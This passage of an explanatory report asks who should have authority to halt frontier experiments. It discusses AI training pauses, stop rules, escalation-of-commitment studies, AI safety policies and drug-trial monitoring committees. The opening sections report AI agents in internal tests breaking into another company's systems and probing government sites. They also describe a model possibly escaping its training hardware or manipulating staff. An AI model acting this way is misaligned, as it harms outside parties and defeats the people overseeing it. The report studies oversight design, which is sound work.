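# Who should hold the authority to halt a frontier experiment that its discoverers want to continue

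## The question and the terms it needs

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt an experiment, whether or not the people running it agree. Who should hold it matters in practice wherever research can do serious harm and the researchers have good reasons to continue, as in drug trials, work with dangerous viruses, spaceflight, aviation, and companies that build AI. Suppose a team is three months into training a new AI model, and the results are better than anyone had hoped. A monitoring program then flags a connection from the model's test environment to a computer outside it. The alert may be a bug, but the team can only find out by halting the run, which will delay it by weeks.

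Twice in 2026, OpenAI itself decided whether to pause training of models it wanted to develop. The first decision came in the summer, after AI agents in its internal tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, that its largest planned run was still on hold, and that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to experts in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the computing time used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million by itself. In September, OpenAI paused training again, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government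 Sites*.

A frontier experiment is one that goes beyond what anyone has done before, so that past cases are a poor guide to the danger, and that could seriously harm people, including people who never agreed to take part. Training a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, is an example. The danger can arise long before the public can use the model. Thieves could copy it, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that a sufficiently powerful model could escape from the company's hardware before training is complete. Testing an unreleased model is also a frontier experiment, because testers often give the model tools and sometimes a live internet connection. So is engineering a virus to learn which changes would let it spread more easily, because a successful experiment would produce a more dangerous virus.

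The people who know most about such an experiment are usually invested parties, meaning that their money, reputation, career or belief in the result gives them a stake in its continuing. A company or a university can be an invested party too. Belief matters as much as money, since a virologist with no patent or bonus at stake may still be certain that the work will save lives. Being invested doesn't imply bad faith. In psychology experiments, honest people show escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it.

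### Who could hold the power

The candidates run from the laboratory bench outwards:

- The researchers running the experiment. They tend to see a warning first, and they lose the most by acting on it.
- Any member of the team, however junior. The usual model is the "andon cord" at Toyota, which Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No*, describe: any worker can pull it and stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it.
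- The company's management.
- An internal safety group, made up of employees whose job is to assess the risk.
- A committee of the company's board.
- An outside committee. In medicine this is the data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, an outside group that sees a trial's results by treatment arm while the trial runs and advises whether to continue. A biosafety committee, which reviews and approves work with engineered genes and dangerous organisms, is a halfway case: it sits outside the research team but inside the same institution.
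- A government, through a regulator or by direct order.

Several of the seven candidates can exist in one organisation without any of them having much power to stop an experiment. A binding body can order a stop, while an advisory body can only recommend one to someone who may refuse. A data monitoring committee usually advises the trial's sponsor, the company or institution legally responsible for the trial. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a similar arrangement, in which a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Three of the seven candidates have a role there, but management has the power to decide.

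Rosenbacke and colleagues define control over an AI system strictly, excluding the mere ability to warn, audit or recommend. They observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them, and that outside evaluators at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything. They prefer the practice before a rocket launch, when every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. They also want proof that a company's way of stopping its system works. The company should be able to show that it has used it, or tested it under independent observation, or else admit that it has done neither.

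That standard is demanding, and it probably understates the influence of advice. A sponsor that rejects a committee's recommendation has to explain why if patients are later hurt, and that prospect may be enough to make it comply. But this only works if someone outside learns of the recommendation.

### Five questions inside one

"Who can stop it?" contains five questions that can have different answers: who may stop the experiment, on what evidence, how fast, who may overrule the stop, and who decides whether to restart it.

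Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal divides the authority to halt an experiment among several people. It concerns a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all mental tasks. Any member of the technical staff could order a halt to a training run, and so could the President. A suspicion of extreme and imminent danger would be enough, for instance if the model seemed to be trying to break out of its training environment. One designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people, would carry out the halt. Within about an hour, the employee who ordered the halt would have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need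 approval from steadily more senior people, so a superior could end a pause by declining to extend it. To resume training, the team would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting.

Someone who dislikes the project could use the power to halt it to sabotage or obstruct the work. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, with a quick review to follow. Experts disagree about how quickly a loss of control could unfold, so it is unclear whether this would be fast enough. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an immediate power to halt more cautious, with the need for approval after an hour limiting the damage a saboteur could do.

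A stop rule partly answers the question of evidence. It is a condition, written down beforehand, under which the experiment must halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices reach a level the exchange set while everyone was calm. A research team can similarly commit itself before it has any exciting results to lose. However, a stop rule covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

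Under a default to stop, the experiment halts unless someone shows in time that it is safe to go on. OpenAI adopted a rule of this type in August 2026 for the most serious alerts from its monitoring system. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. In November the company's leaders suggested a similar rule for the whole field in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each new threshold of capability. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is too sweeping, but it has force if developers judge their own demonstrations, because the strictness of a default to stop depends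 on who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

The restart decision is the decision to resume an experiment after a halt. It is easy to overlook because it comes after the alarm has subsided, and it may belong to someone other than whoever stopped the experiment. If an employee can halt a run at night but their manager can resume it in the morning without giving a reason, the employee can only delay the run by a few hours.

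### Late stops and false stops

Anyone with the authority to halt an experiment can make two kinds of mistake. A late stop comes after avoidable harm. A false stop halts an experiment that should have continued, which can also hurt people. If a trial of an effective drug ends for no good reason, patients wait longer for the drug.

A small calculation shows how the two errors depend on who decides. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real experiment. Let p be the probability that continuing leads to harm, H the size of that harm and D the cost of delay, with H and D in the same units. Assume also that stopping prevents the harm completely. Continuing then costs p × H on average and stopping costs D, so it makes sense to stop when

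p × H > D, or equivalently p > D / H.

With a harm of 100 and a delay of 1, the threshold is 1%.

Now suppose the person deciding counts only their own losses. A researcher who bears all of the delay but a tenth of the harm weighs p × 10 against 1, and stops only above 10%. A monitor who bears all of the harm but a tenth of the delay weighs p × 100 against 0.1, and stops above 0.1%. If the probability of harm after a warning sign is 3%, the researcher continues, although the expected harm is three times the loss from delay. If it is 0.5%, the monitor stops the experiment, although the expected harm is half the loss from delay. Moving the decision from the researcher to the monitor removes the late stops but introduces false ones.

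In this example, the researcher's worst mistake, at just under 10%, is to accept an expected harm of nearly 10 to avoid a loss of 1. The monitor's worst mistake, at just over 0.1%, is to accept a loss of 1 to avoid an expected harm of about 0.1. The researcher's mistakes are therefore about ten times worse each. But faint warnings may be far more common than strong ones, and if they are more than roughly ten times as common, the monitor's mistakes add up to the larger loss. The case for a separate monitor therefore depends partly on how often false alarms occur, which varies a great deal between fields.

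A person's threshold for halting the experiment depends on the ratio between their share of the harm and their share of the delay, rather than on their distance from the experiment as such. Someone who bears a tenth of each would stop at exactly 1%, the right threshold. Someone who bears neither has no personal stake, so their decision depends on their sense of duty and the information they get to see.

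Changing the numbers helps explain some of the rules above. If the halt takes so long to carry out that half the harm has already happened, it prevents a loss of only 50, and the threshold doubles to 2%. If the halt lasts an hour instead of weeks and the resulting loss is 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.01%. This is the best argument for letting a junior employee impose a short pause on weak evidence while reserving long pauses for the board.

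Decisions to halt are easy to misjudge afterwards. Stopping at a 3% risk is right, even though 97 times out of 100 nothing would have happened anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviews to judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether people disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. If managers treat every uneventful halt as a blunder, their staff will soon start stopping late.

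The calculation is also generous to the researcher because it assumes that the researcher and the monitor assign the same value to p.

### Frontier safety policies

For AI, the nearest thing to a written answer to the five questions is a frontier safety policy, in which a company publishes which safeguards different model capabilities require and what happens if those safeguards are missing. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The policies distinguish halting deployment, which means holding back a model or withdrawing it from use, from halting development, which means stopping training. Holding back a release does not protect against theft of the model or dangers that arise during training. G42, an AI company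 in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it lacks the necessary protections against misuse, and pauses development if it lacks the necessary security. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment only, and Magic and NVIDIA for development only. The count is already dated in places because companies revise their policies. It uses version 2.2 of the policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, while METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.

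The policies have begun to carry legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. It also notes that companies can use such policies to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The researchers scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies addressed pausing development only in phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and the researchers could not tell from the policies who had the final decision or a veto.

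## Why people invested in a project stop it late

A researcher and an outside monitor can see the same warning sign and disagree about how likely continuing is to cause harm. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people who chose a course of action judge it more leniently than people who had no part in the choice. Their experiments are the main evidence for taking the authority to stop a project away from the people running it, but that evidence is weaker than the experiments' fame suggests.

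### Staw's experiment and its replications

The founding study is *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to play the financial officer of a company with falling profits. The company had $10 million to put into one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that another officer had chosen it. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined, or the reverse. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

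The students fell into four groups, depending on whether they had made the first choice or inherited it and whether the results were good or bad. Those who had made the choice and then watched it fail gave the division chosen earlier about $13 million of the $20 million, while the other three groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw's explanation was self-justification. Cutting off the money means admitting a mistake, so the person who made it spends more in the hope of proving the choice right.

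Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis after seeing the data. On average, participants gave these amounts to the division that had received the first investment, in millions of dollars:

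| | Made the first choice | Inherited the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Division recovered | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Division kept declining | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Staw's main result does not appear in these data. People who had backed a losing division gave it less than half of the new money, and less than people who had backed a successful one gave theirs. But people who had chosen a division themselves gave it more than people who had inherited the choice, whether it had done well or badly. The effect is moderate, and if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had made the choice would have given more about six times out of ten.

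For the question of who should be able to stop an experiment, the comparison between the columns matters more than Staw's headline finding. If someone else would have cut a failing project's budget sooner, it makes little difference whether an invested party increases the budget or merely cuts it too slowly. The relevant gap is the $1.42 million in the bottom row, about 7% of the money available. It is the smaller of the two gaps, and Dhanda and colleagues don't list it among the statistically significant differences between pairs of groups. So the replication supports a general attachment to one's own choices better than a specific failure to respond to bad news.

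Other attempts to replicate Staw's result have given it less support. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran a Polish translation of his experiment with 365 participants and found no effect of responsibility. But they left out the brief written justification that Staw's students gave for their first choice, because they thought it would confuse the result. If self-justification causes the effect, the omission could have removed it. Laboratory heads are closer to Staw's students, since they have usually defended their projects in writing many times before anything goes wrong. Białek and colleagues also list earlier attempts with mixed results, including one that found escalation in German participants but not in Chinese ones.

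Singer and Singer (1986) tested only people who had made the original choice themselves and then received bad news. These participants either reduced the funding or split it evenly. Because the study had no group that inherited the choice, it can't show whether newcomers would have cut more.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, which statistically pooled many studies and found that personal responsibility increases escalation. However, most of those studies asked people what they would do with imaginary money, and pooling cannot correct that weakness.

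### Real money, and errors in both directions

Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, used real money and a task with a right answer. Their participants played a simplified form of poker against a computer. In the second of three experiments, 49 people played 150 rounds each. A player began a round with 150 points and could invest 50 of them after seeing most of the cards. One more card then appeared, and the player had to decide whether to invest the remaining 100. Quitting at that stage kept 100 points. Continuing paid 300 for a win and nothing for a loss. If p is the probability of losing, and ties are ignored, continuing is worth 300 × (1 − p), so a player should go on when

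300 × (1 − p) > 100, or equivalently p < 2/3.

The player made the first investment in a third of the rounds. A computer program made it at random in another third, and a second program made it according to the odds in the rest. The players knew which program was which.

Players often continued when the odds were clearly against them, and often quit when the odds were good. At the same probability of losing, they were most likely to continue if they had made the first investment themselves, less likely if the program that followed the odds had made it, and least likely if the random program had. Responsibility for the first investment therefore led to more late stops on bad hands and fewer false stops on good ones.

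One would expect this pattern if separation shifts errors from one kind to the other. People clung to their own projects too long, and newcomers tended to make the opposite mistake of giving up too early.

### Responsibility or belief

People who choose a project usually do so because they think it is the better one. They may stay loyal to it after bad news because they still hold that opinion, rather than to save face. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey tested this in two experiments in *Preference-based escalation* (2009). Participants who agreed with a choice they had not made reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Once the researchers accounted for preferences, responsibility for the original choice had no further effect.

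Doerflinger and colleagues disagree in part. Before the game, they asked players whether they would invest in each hand, and responsibility still had an effect after they controlled for the answers. But they recorded only yes or no, so some of the effect they attribute to responsibility could be due to the difference between a mild preference and a strong one. The meta-analysis found a small effect of preference, but considered it too small to explain the whole effect of responsibility.

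The dispute matters because persistence that comes from belief can be rational, and it needs a different remedy from persistence that comes from self-justification. Suppose a warning sign is five times as likely to appear in a dangerous experiment as in a safe one. A researcher who put the risk at 0.1% beforehand should raise it to about 0.5%, and a monitor who put it at 1% should raise it to about 4.8%. If stopping makes sense above 1%, the researcher continues and the monitor stops, and both have reasoned correctly from their starting estimates. Giving the monitor the decision improves it only if the monitor's starting estimate was better.

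If belief keeps a project going, replacing the decision-maker may change nothing, because a successor who shares the belief will continue the project even with no past decision to defend. Replacement can also fail if the successor sympathises with the predecessor. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky found in *Vicarious entrapment* (2009) that people who felt connected to the first decision-maker put more money into that person's failing investment. An internal safety group whose members joined the company because they admire its research may share the researchers' belief in a project and feel connected to them, even if the group is separate on the organisation chart.

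### Rules, accountability and new decision-makers

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards keeping it on the market. The researchers then tested five aids to the decision. Neither better information nor having the executives commit at launch to their own decision rule helped much. The most effective aids were having them commit to a rule already set for them and giving the decision to stop or continue to someone new.

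The more surprising finding is that writing a stop rule early was not enough when the people bound by the rule had written it themselves. They may have set a standard so low that the product could hardly fail it, or set a sensible one and then explained away the product's failure to meet it. In the first case someone else needs to write the rule, and in the second someone else needs to enforce it. Frontier safety policies are exposed to both problems because each company writes its own policy and can revise it.

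A gentler option is to let the same people decide but hold them accountable for the decision. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in the early 1990s that some forms of accountability reduced escalation. In 2021 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials as closely as they could but failed to reproduce this result. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records the attempt as a whole as failed. Requiring researchers to explain their decisions may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it is a weak substitute for letting someone else decide.

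The best-known field study of what happens when the decision-maker changes is *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), which followed 132 California banks over nine years. A bank sets money aside when it expects a borrower to default, and writes the loan off when it gives up hope of repayment. Both steps amount to admitting that the loan was a mistake. The study found that after senior managers left, the banks set aside more for bad loans and wrote more of them off.

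The study involved real money and careers, which makes it a useful complement to the experiments. But managers don't leave at random, and new managers, though they have no stake in their predecessors' loans, have their own reason to write them off early. Losses declared in a new manager's first year look like the predecessor's fault and make later years look better. Some of the extra write-offs may have been overdue, but others may have been of loans that the borrowers would eventually have repaid.

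### What happens below the threshold

The finding that should most worry supporters of separation also comes from banking. Banks try to limit escalation by intervening when a loan deteriorates. Once staff place a borrower in a sufficiently risky category, the loan gets closer monitoring or a different decision-maker. This rule gives staff a reason to understate the risk, and *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that they were reluctant to place borrowers in a category that would trigger the intervention.

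The problem applies to any threshold that, once crossed, takes control away from the people who measure it. Suppose an AI company's board takes over decisions about a model once tests show a certain dangerous capability. The team that runs the tests can repeat a borderline one, choose a stricter definition of success, or wait for the next version of the model before reporting. Each step may be defensible, and nobody has to lie. The board then learns of the danger later than it would have if the team had kept control either way, and until then the records show a model safely below the threshold.

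Giving an outside body more power makes its decisions more effective when a case reaches it, but it also makes the people inside the project more anxious to keep cases away. A body that can only ask questions is less threatening and might hear about problems sooner, though it can do less about them. A false alarm that delays work by three months will discourage reports more than one that delays it by an afternoon.

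Separation may still benefit the bank overall, if the loans that do reach the threshold are handled much better. The motive for avoiding it is not always selfish either, since a loan officer may sincerely expect a struggling business to recover and fear that intervention would make it fail. But McNamara, Moon and Bromiley's result does show that the right to decide achieves little without access to the evidence. An outside body that waits for the research team to refer a problem depends on the judgement it was created to check. It needs to see the raw results itself, or to have someone other than the team take the measurements. Checking some cases that the team has classified as harmless would also make avoidance easier to detect.

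Outside oversight and divided responsibility require substantial resources and have adverse effects of their own, according to *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, an article in *Psychological Science*. A small university laboratory, for example, can't afford a second team to read all its data.

### The case for leaving the decision with the researchers

Researchers know their work better than anyone who might decide in their place. They know which sensor gives false readings on humid days, which odd results have turned up before without consequence, and which are new. A monitor without that knowledge has to treat many harmless anomalies as possible dangers, and will either stop the experiment too often or end up asking the researchers what to think. The quality of the decision depends on the estimate of risk, and the researchers may well have the best one.

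Persistence is also sometimes right. Difficult research goes badly for long periods before it works, and an outsider who sees only the bad period will want to end it. Staw's experiment can't distinguish stubbornness from good judgement because its scenario has no correct answer, since a division that is losing money may be where an investment would do most good. In the poker experiments, which do have a correct answer, players who had not made the first investment gave up too many good hands. Patients would lose out if the same tendency ended a trial of a useful treatment.

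This is a serious argument, and it is strongest on technical questions. The people who wrote the software can usually settle fastest whether a software fault caused an alarm. The argument is weaker on how much risk other people should bear for the sake of the result, because knowing the work well gives a researcher no special authority over that. It also weakens as an experiment moves further from anything done before. A virologist's experience with a familiar strain is a poor guide to an engineered one, and years of uneventful work can make a rare accident seem less likely than it is.

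Researchers can also inform the decision without making it. A separate decision-maker can ask for their estimate, question them and hear their reasons for continuing. The banking evidence suggests that people may slant what they report when they dislike what will follow, but an estimate that researchers have to defend to someone else is still easier to challenge than one they act on privately. This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of their knowledge when there is time for it, but if a decision has to be made in minutes, the people who understand the system may be the only ones able to make it.

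### From students and bankers to laboratories

None of these studies observed scientists deciding whether to halt a dangerous experiment. Staw's students had no career or money at stake and had spent a few minutes on their projects. Real researchers have spent years on theirs, and some clinical investigators own part of the company whose treatment they are testing. These differences suggest that attachment would be stronger in a laboratory. But researchers also work with critical colleagues and are trained to take unwelcome results seriously. How far these influences offset the attachment is unknown.

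The closest evidence comes from product development. Gary Cupit, then a vice-president at the drug company Novartis, told Pharmaceutical Executive that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should" (*Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug*, 2004). At the magazine's figure of $30,000 a day for a drug in clinical trials, the extra year costs about $11 million. This is one executive's impression, but it comes from an industry where scientific results decide whether a project continues. Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, found that managers become more committed to innovative products than to modest improvements on old ones. They suggested that excitement may be the reason, and frontier experiments are among the most exciting research.

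All of this work concerns losses to the company or the investor. In the experiments this report covers, much of the harm would fall on patients or strangers. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their employer's money, or less careful because they don't bear the harm themselves. The investment studies can't show which.

The term "escalation of commitment" describes loyalty to a failing course of action, but a frontier experiment can be most dangerous when it is succeeding. A virus that spreads more easily after each modification is a success by the experiment's standards, and so is an AI model that gains abilities nobody expected. The top row of the replication's table is more relevant to these cases. After good results, the people who had made the choice gave their division $2.47 million more than those who had inherited it, a larger gap than after bad results.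 Those participants were responding to profits, with no sign of danger to anyone. A research team whose experiment is going well and has just set off an alarm receives good and bad news at once, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

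## Data monitoring committees and two drug trials that were halted

Researchers who test a new drug usually have a stake in the outcome, and its developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In many large trials, though, a data monitoring committee reviews the evidence that would show whether to stop, and neither the researchers nor the company sees it.

The arrangement follows from how a randomised trial works. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the new drug or a placebo or the usual treatment, and in a double-blind trial neither the patients nor their doctors know who received which. If a patient in a heart-drug trial dies of a heart attack, the doctors can't tell whether the drug caused the death, because some people with heart disease die anyway. The harm can be detected only when someone compares the total deaths in each group.

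### The Greenberg report

In 1965 the US National Heart Institute began the Coronary Drug Project, which compared five drugs that alter blood fats with a placebo in 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack. At first the investigators saw the results as they accumulated. The institute was unsure how to oversee so large a study, and in 1967 it received advice from a committee led by Bernard Greenberg. The committee's main recommendations, quoted by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006) in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, were that senior scientists who contribute no data to a study should advise on it and that there must be a way to end a study early. In April 1968 the project's Policy Board, a group of outside scientists, recommended that the investigators stop seeing the outcome data and that a new Safety Monitoring Committee review them instead.

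That first committee was less independent than its successors. It included staff of the institute and of the centre that processed the data, the chairman of the investigators' steering committee, and one statistician from outside the study. More outsiders joined later. The committee also had no power to order a halt, and took its concerns to the Policy Board, which advised the institute.

The idea spread to almost all large trials that the institute funded, and later to industry. According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, it rested on the judgements that someone has to watch the results as they come in, for the patients' sake, and that people closely involved in a trial can't be fully objective about them.

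### How a committee works

The sponsor, or a steering committee that runs the trial for it, usually appoints the monitoring committee's members. Most are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. Riskier trials may add an ethicist. The FDA recommends that members have no other role in the trial and no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee for serving. It also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment, which guards against the tendency Schulz-Hardt and colleagues observed for people to persist with something because they believe in it.

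Strict independence can exclude the people who know most about a drug, since they have often worked with the company that makes it. DeMets and colleagues would accept an expert from the same university as one of the investigators if nobody else was as well qualified. They would not automatically exclude someone who owns shares in the sponsor, provided the member discloses them and does not vote where the shares are relevant. The sponsor still chooses the committee, and no rule removes that conflict.

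A written charter sets out how often the committee meets, what data it receives, who may attend, its quorum and what it may recommend. Either the sponsor or the committee drafts it and the other agrees, ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter should also contain the statistical criteria for ending the trial early. Because both sides must agree to the charter, the stop rule needs the consent of people who do not run the trial, which makes it more like the ready-made rules that worked on the executives Boulding, Morgan and Staelin studied.

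Committee meetings begin with an open session, in which the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, missing data and other practical matters with the members. The sponsor and investigators leave before the closed session, in which a statistician presents the results by treatment arm. The FDA prefers this statistician to be independent of the sponsor and to have no say in changes to the trial. Some committees add an executive session for voting members only.

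There are good reasons to keep interim results from everyone outside the committee. Suppose that, a year into a trial, the new drug appears to be working better than the placebo. A doctor who knows this may hesitate to enrol a very sick patient who could be given the placebo, or may judge a doubtful symptom more leniently in a patient who seems to be on the drug. The two groups would no longer be comparable, and the trial could not show whether the drug works. The FDA treats results as unblinded even when the arms are labelled only A and B, because the size of the difference between them already reveals a good deal.

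Secrecy also keeps people with a stake in the trial from arguing about the results. Investigators and doctors who have not seen the difference between the arms cannot explain it away or play it down, the way bank staff played down risky loans. A clinic can still be slow to report a death, however.

US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot consent. The FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness. But it concedes that a committee may be impractical if a trial enrols and treats everyone quickly, so some short trials have no independent body that can effectively halt them.

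### Advice and its force

The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) states that the committee is advisory and that the sponsor, not the committee, can stop a study. The FDA also leaves the final decision to the sponsor. Although Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, a commentary from a company that provides services to trials, says the FDA's guidance is not in effect, the rule itself isn't in dispute. ICH E6(R3), the international standard for running trials, adopted in January 2025, also describes a committee that recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial.

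The European Medicines Agency expects a sponsor that refuses a data monitoring committee's advice to justify the refusal in writing. If the committee recommended stopping the trial, the agency also strongly advises the sponsor to inform the ethics committees and regulators. Before refusing, the sponsor should try to reach agreement with the committee, because investigators who hear two opposing answers would be in an impossible position. Recruitment can pause while the committee consults outside experts. If the sponsor's representative still objects, the committee and the experts can meet senior managers who have the power to decide and no part in the trial. If they still cannot agree, the agency accepts that the committee may see no choice but to go to a regulator or an ethics committee, some of which can stop a trial themselves.

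So the committee has no binding power, but it has sole access to the evidence and can bypass the sponsor. That is much more than most outside evaluators of AI models have, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

### Why stop rules need statistics

A committee that looks at the results often enough will sooner or later see a frightening or exciting difference that is due to chance. To see how large a chance difference can be, take two arms of equal size in which a and b patients have died. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to fall in either arm, and the gap between the totals will typically be about the square root of all the deaths. This typical gap is the standard error. A rough measure of how surprising the result is, in standard errors, is therefore

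z = (a − b) / √(a + b).

With 60 deaths in one arm and 40 in the other, z is 20 / 10 = 2. Researchers call a result significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, because a drug that neither helps nor harms would produce a gap that large in only 5% of trials.

The 5% chance of a false alarm holds for one look at the data. DeMets and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 8% with two looks and about 14% with five, so a committee that applied the ordinary standard at five meetings would nearly triple its risk. Five unrelated tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The actual figure for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the one before, so the results tend to be similar.

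The Greenberg report's call for regular reviews stimulated research on this problem, according to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*. A widely used solution, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, demands very strong evidence early on and relaxes towards the end. For five equally spaced looks, the limit at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors:

| Look | Limit (standard errors) | How often chance alone would produce such a gap at a single look |
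|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

The chance of a false alarm across all five looks stays at 5%. If 100 patients die between one look and the next, the rule requires the same difference every time, about 46 more deaths in one arm than in the other. At the first look this means 73 deaths against 27, an enormous effect, and at the last it means 273 against 227. The early looks barely raise the final limit, which is only slightly above the usual 1.96.

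The limits for stopping a trial because of harm are often looser than those for stopping it because of benefit. The FDA considers it usually appropriate to demand less proof of harm. If a committee wrongly concludes that a new drug is harmful, future patients miss out on a new treatment, which is a real loss if the drug works, but if it wrongly concludes that the drug is beneficial, doctors may give a useless or dangerous medicine to millions. Measuring the harm more precisely is also not worth any participant's life. DeMets and colleagues observe that investigators generally have no interest in proving harm to the usual standard of significance.

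The argument is weaker if doctors already prescribe the drug. A trial that ends on weak evidence may not persuade them to stop prescribing it, and patients outside the trial will then keep taking a dangerous drug.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

By the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack patients with extra heartbeats starting in the lower chambers of the heart had a fourfold higher death rate, and that two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats very effectively. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describe a widespread belief that the drugs would therefore save lives, although earlier trials of drugs for irregular heartbeats had not shown fewer deaths. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than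 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by the spring of 1989.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, successor to the institute behind the Coronary Drug Project, sponsored a trial to settle the matter. It planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms from their extra beats. The patients first tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine. Those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% then received, at random, either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo, so the trial tested the drugs on the patients they appeared to suit best.

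The investigators planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. Demonstrating harm was not their main aim, and they doubted that a monitoring committee would let a trial run long enough to prove it. When the committee met in March 1987, before any patient had enrolled, it asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a limit for harm. The members did not expect to need that limit, and they called it advisory so that they could use their judgement.

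The committee saw the first deaths in September 1988. It had decided to review coded data, so the arms were labeled only Drug X and Drug Y. Three of 576 patients on X had died suddenly, and 19 of 571 on Y, a gap of 3.4 standard errors by the rough formula above. The committee did not ask which drug was which. It made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months, because the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected by the end of the trial, and the trial was meant to measure long-term effects.

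Drug Y was the real treatment. The result had already crossed the limit for harm, which was less extreme so early in the trial than an O'Brien-Fleming limit. The clinics had not yet reported every death, which DeMets and Friedman give as a reason to be lenient about what looks in hindsight like a late stop. When the coordinating centre later collected the missing reports, the September figures became 10 against 22, a gap of only 2.1 standard errors and inside the limit. A committee that had halted the trial in September would later have lost much of its evidence.

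The decision to stay blind is harder to defend, since the members could have opened the codes at any time. A looser standard for harm is useless to people who don't know whether the data show harm or benefit. Members who shared the general optimism about the drugs could easily have supposed that Y was the placebo, though there is no record that they did.

The coordinating centre kept checking the figures every month. In late January 1989 it told the institute that the difference had grown, and on 13 February the institute received the results with the drugs named. The committee learned of them in a conference call on 2 March. It asked the centre to verify the treatment codes, since a mix-up would have reversed the conclusion, and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. It then waited for its regular meeting on 16 and 17 April. By that time 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died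 suddenly, compared with nine on the matching placebos. Deaths from any cause numbered 56 on the drugs and 22 on the placebos, in groups of about 730 each.

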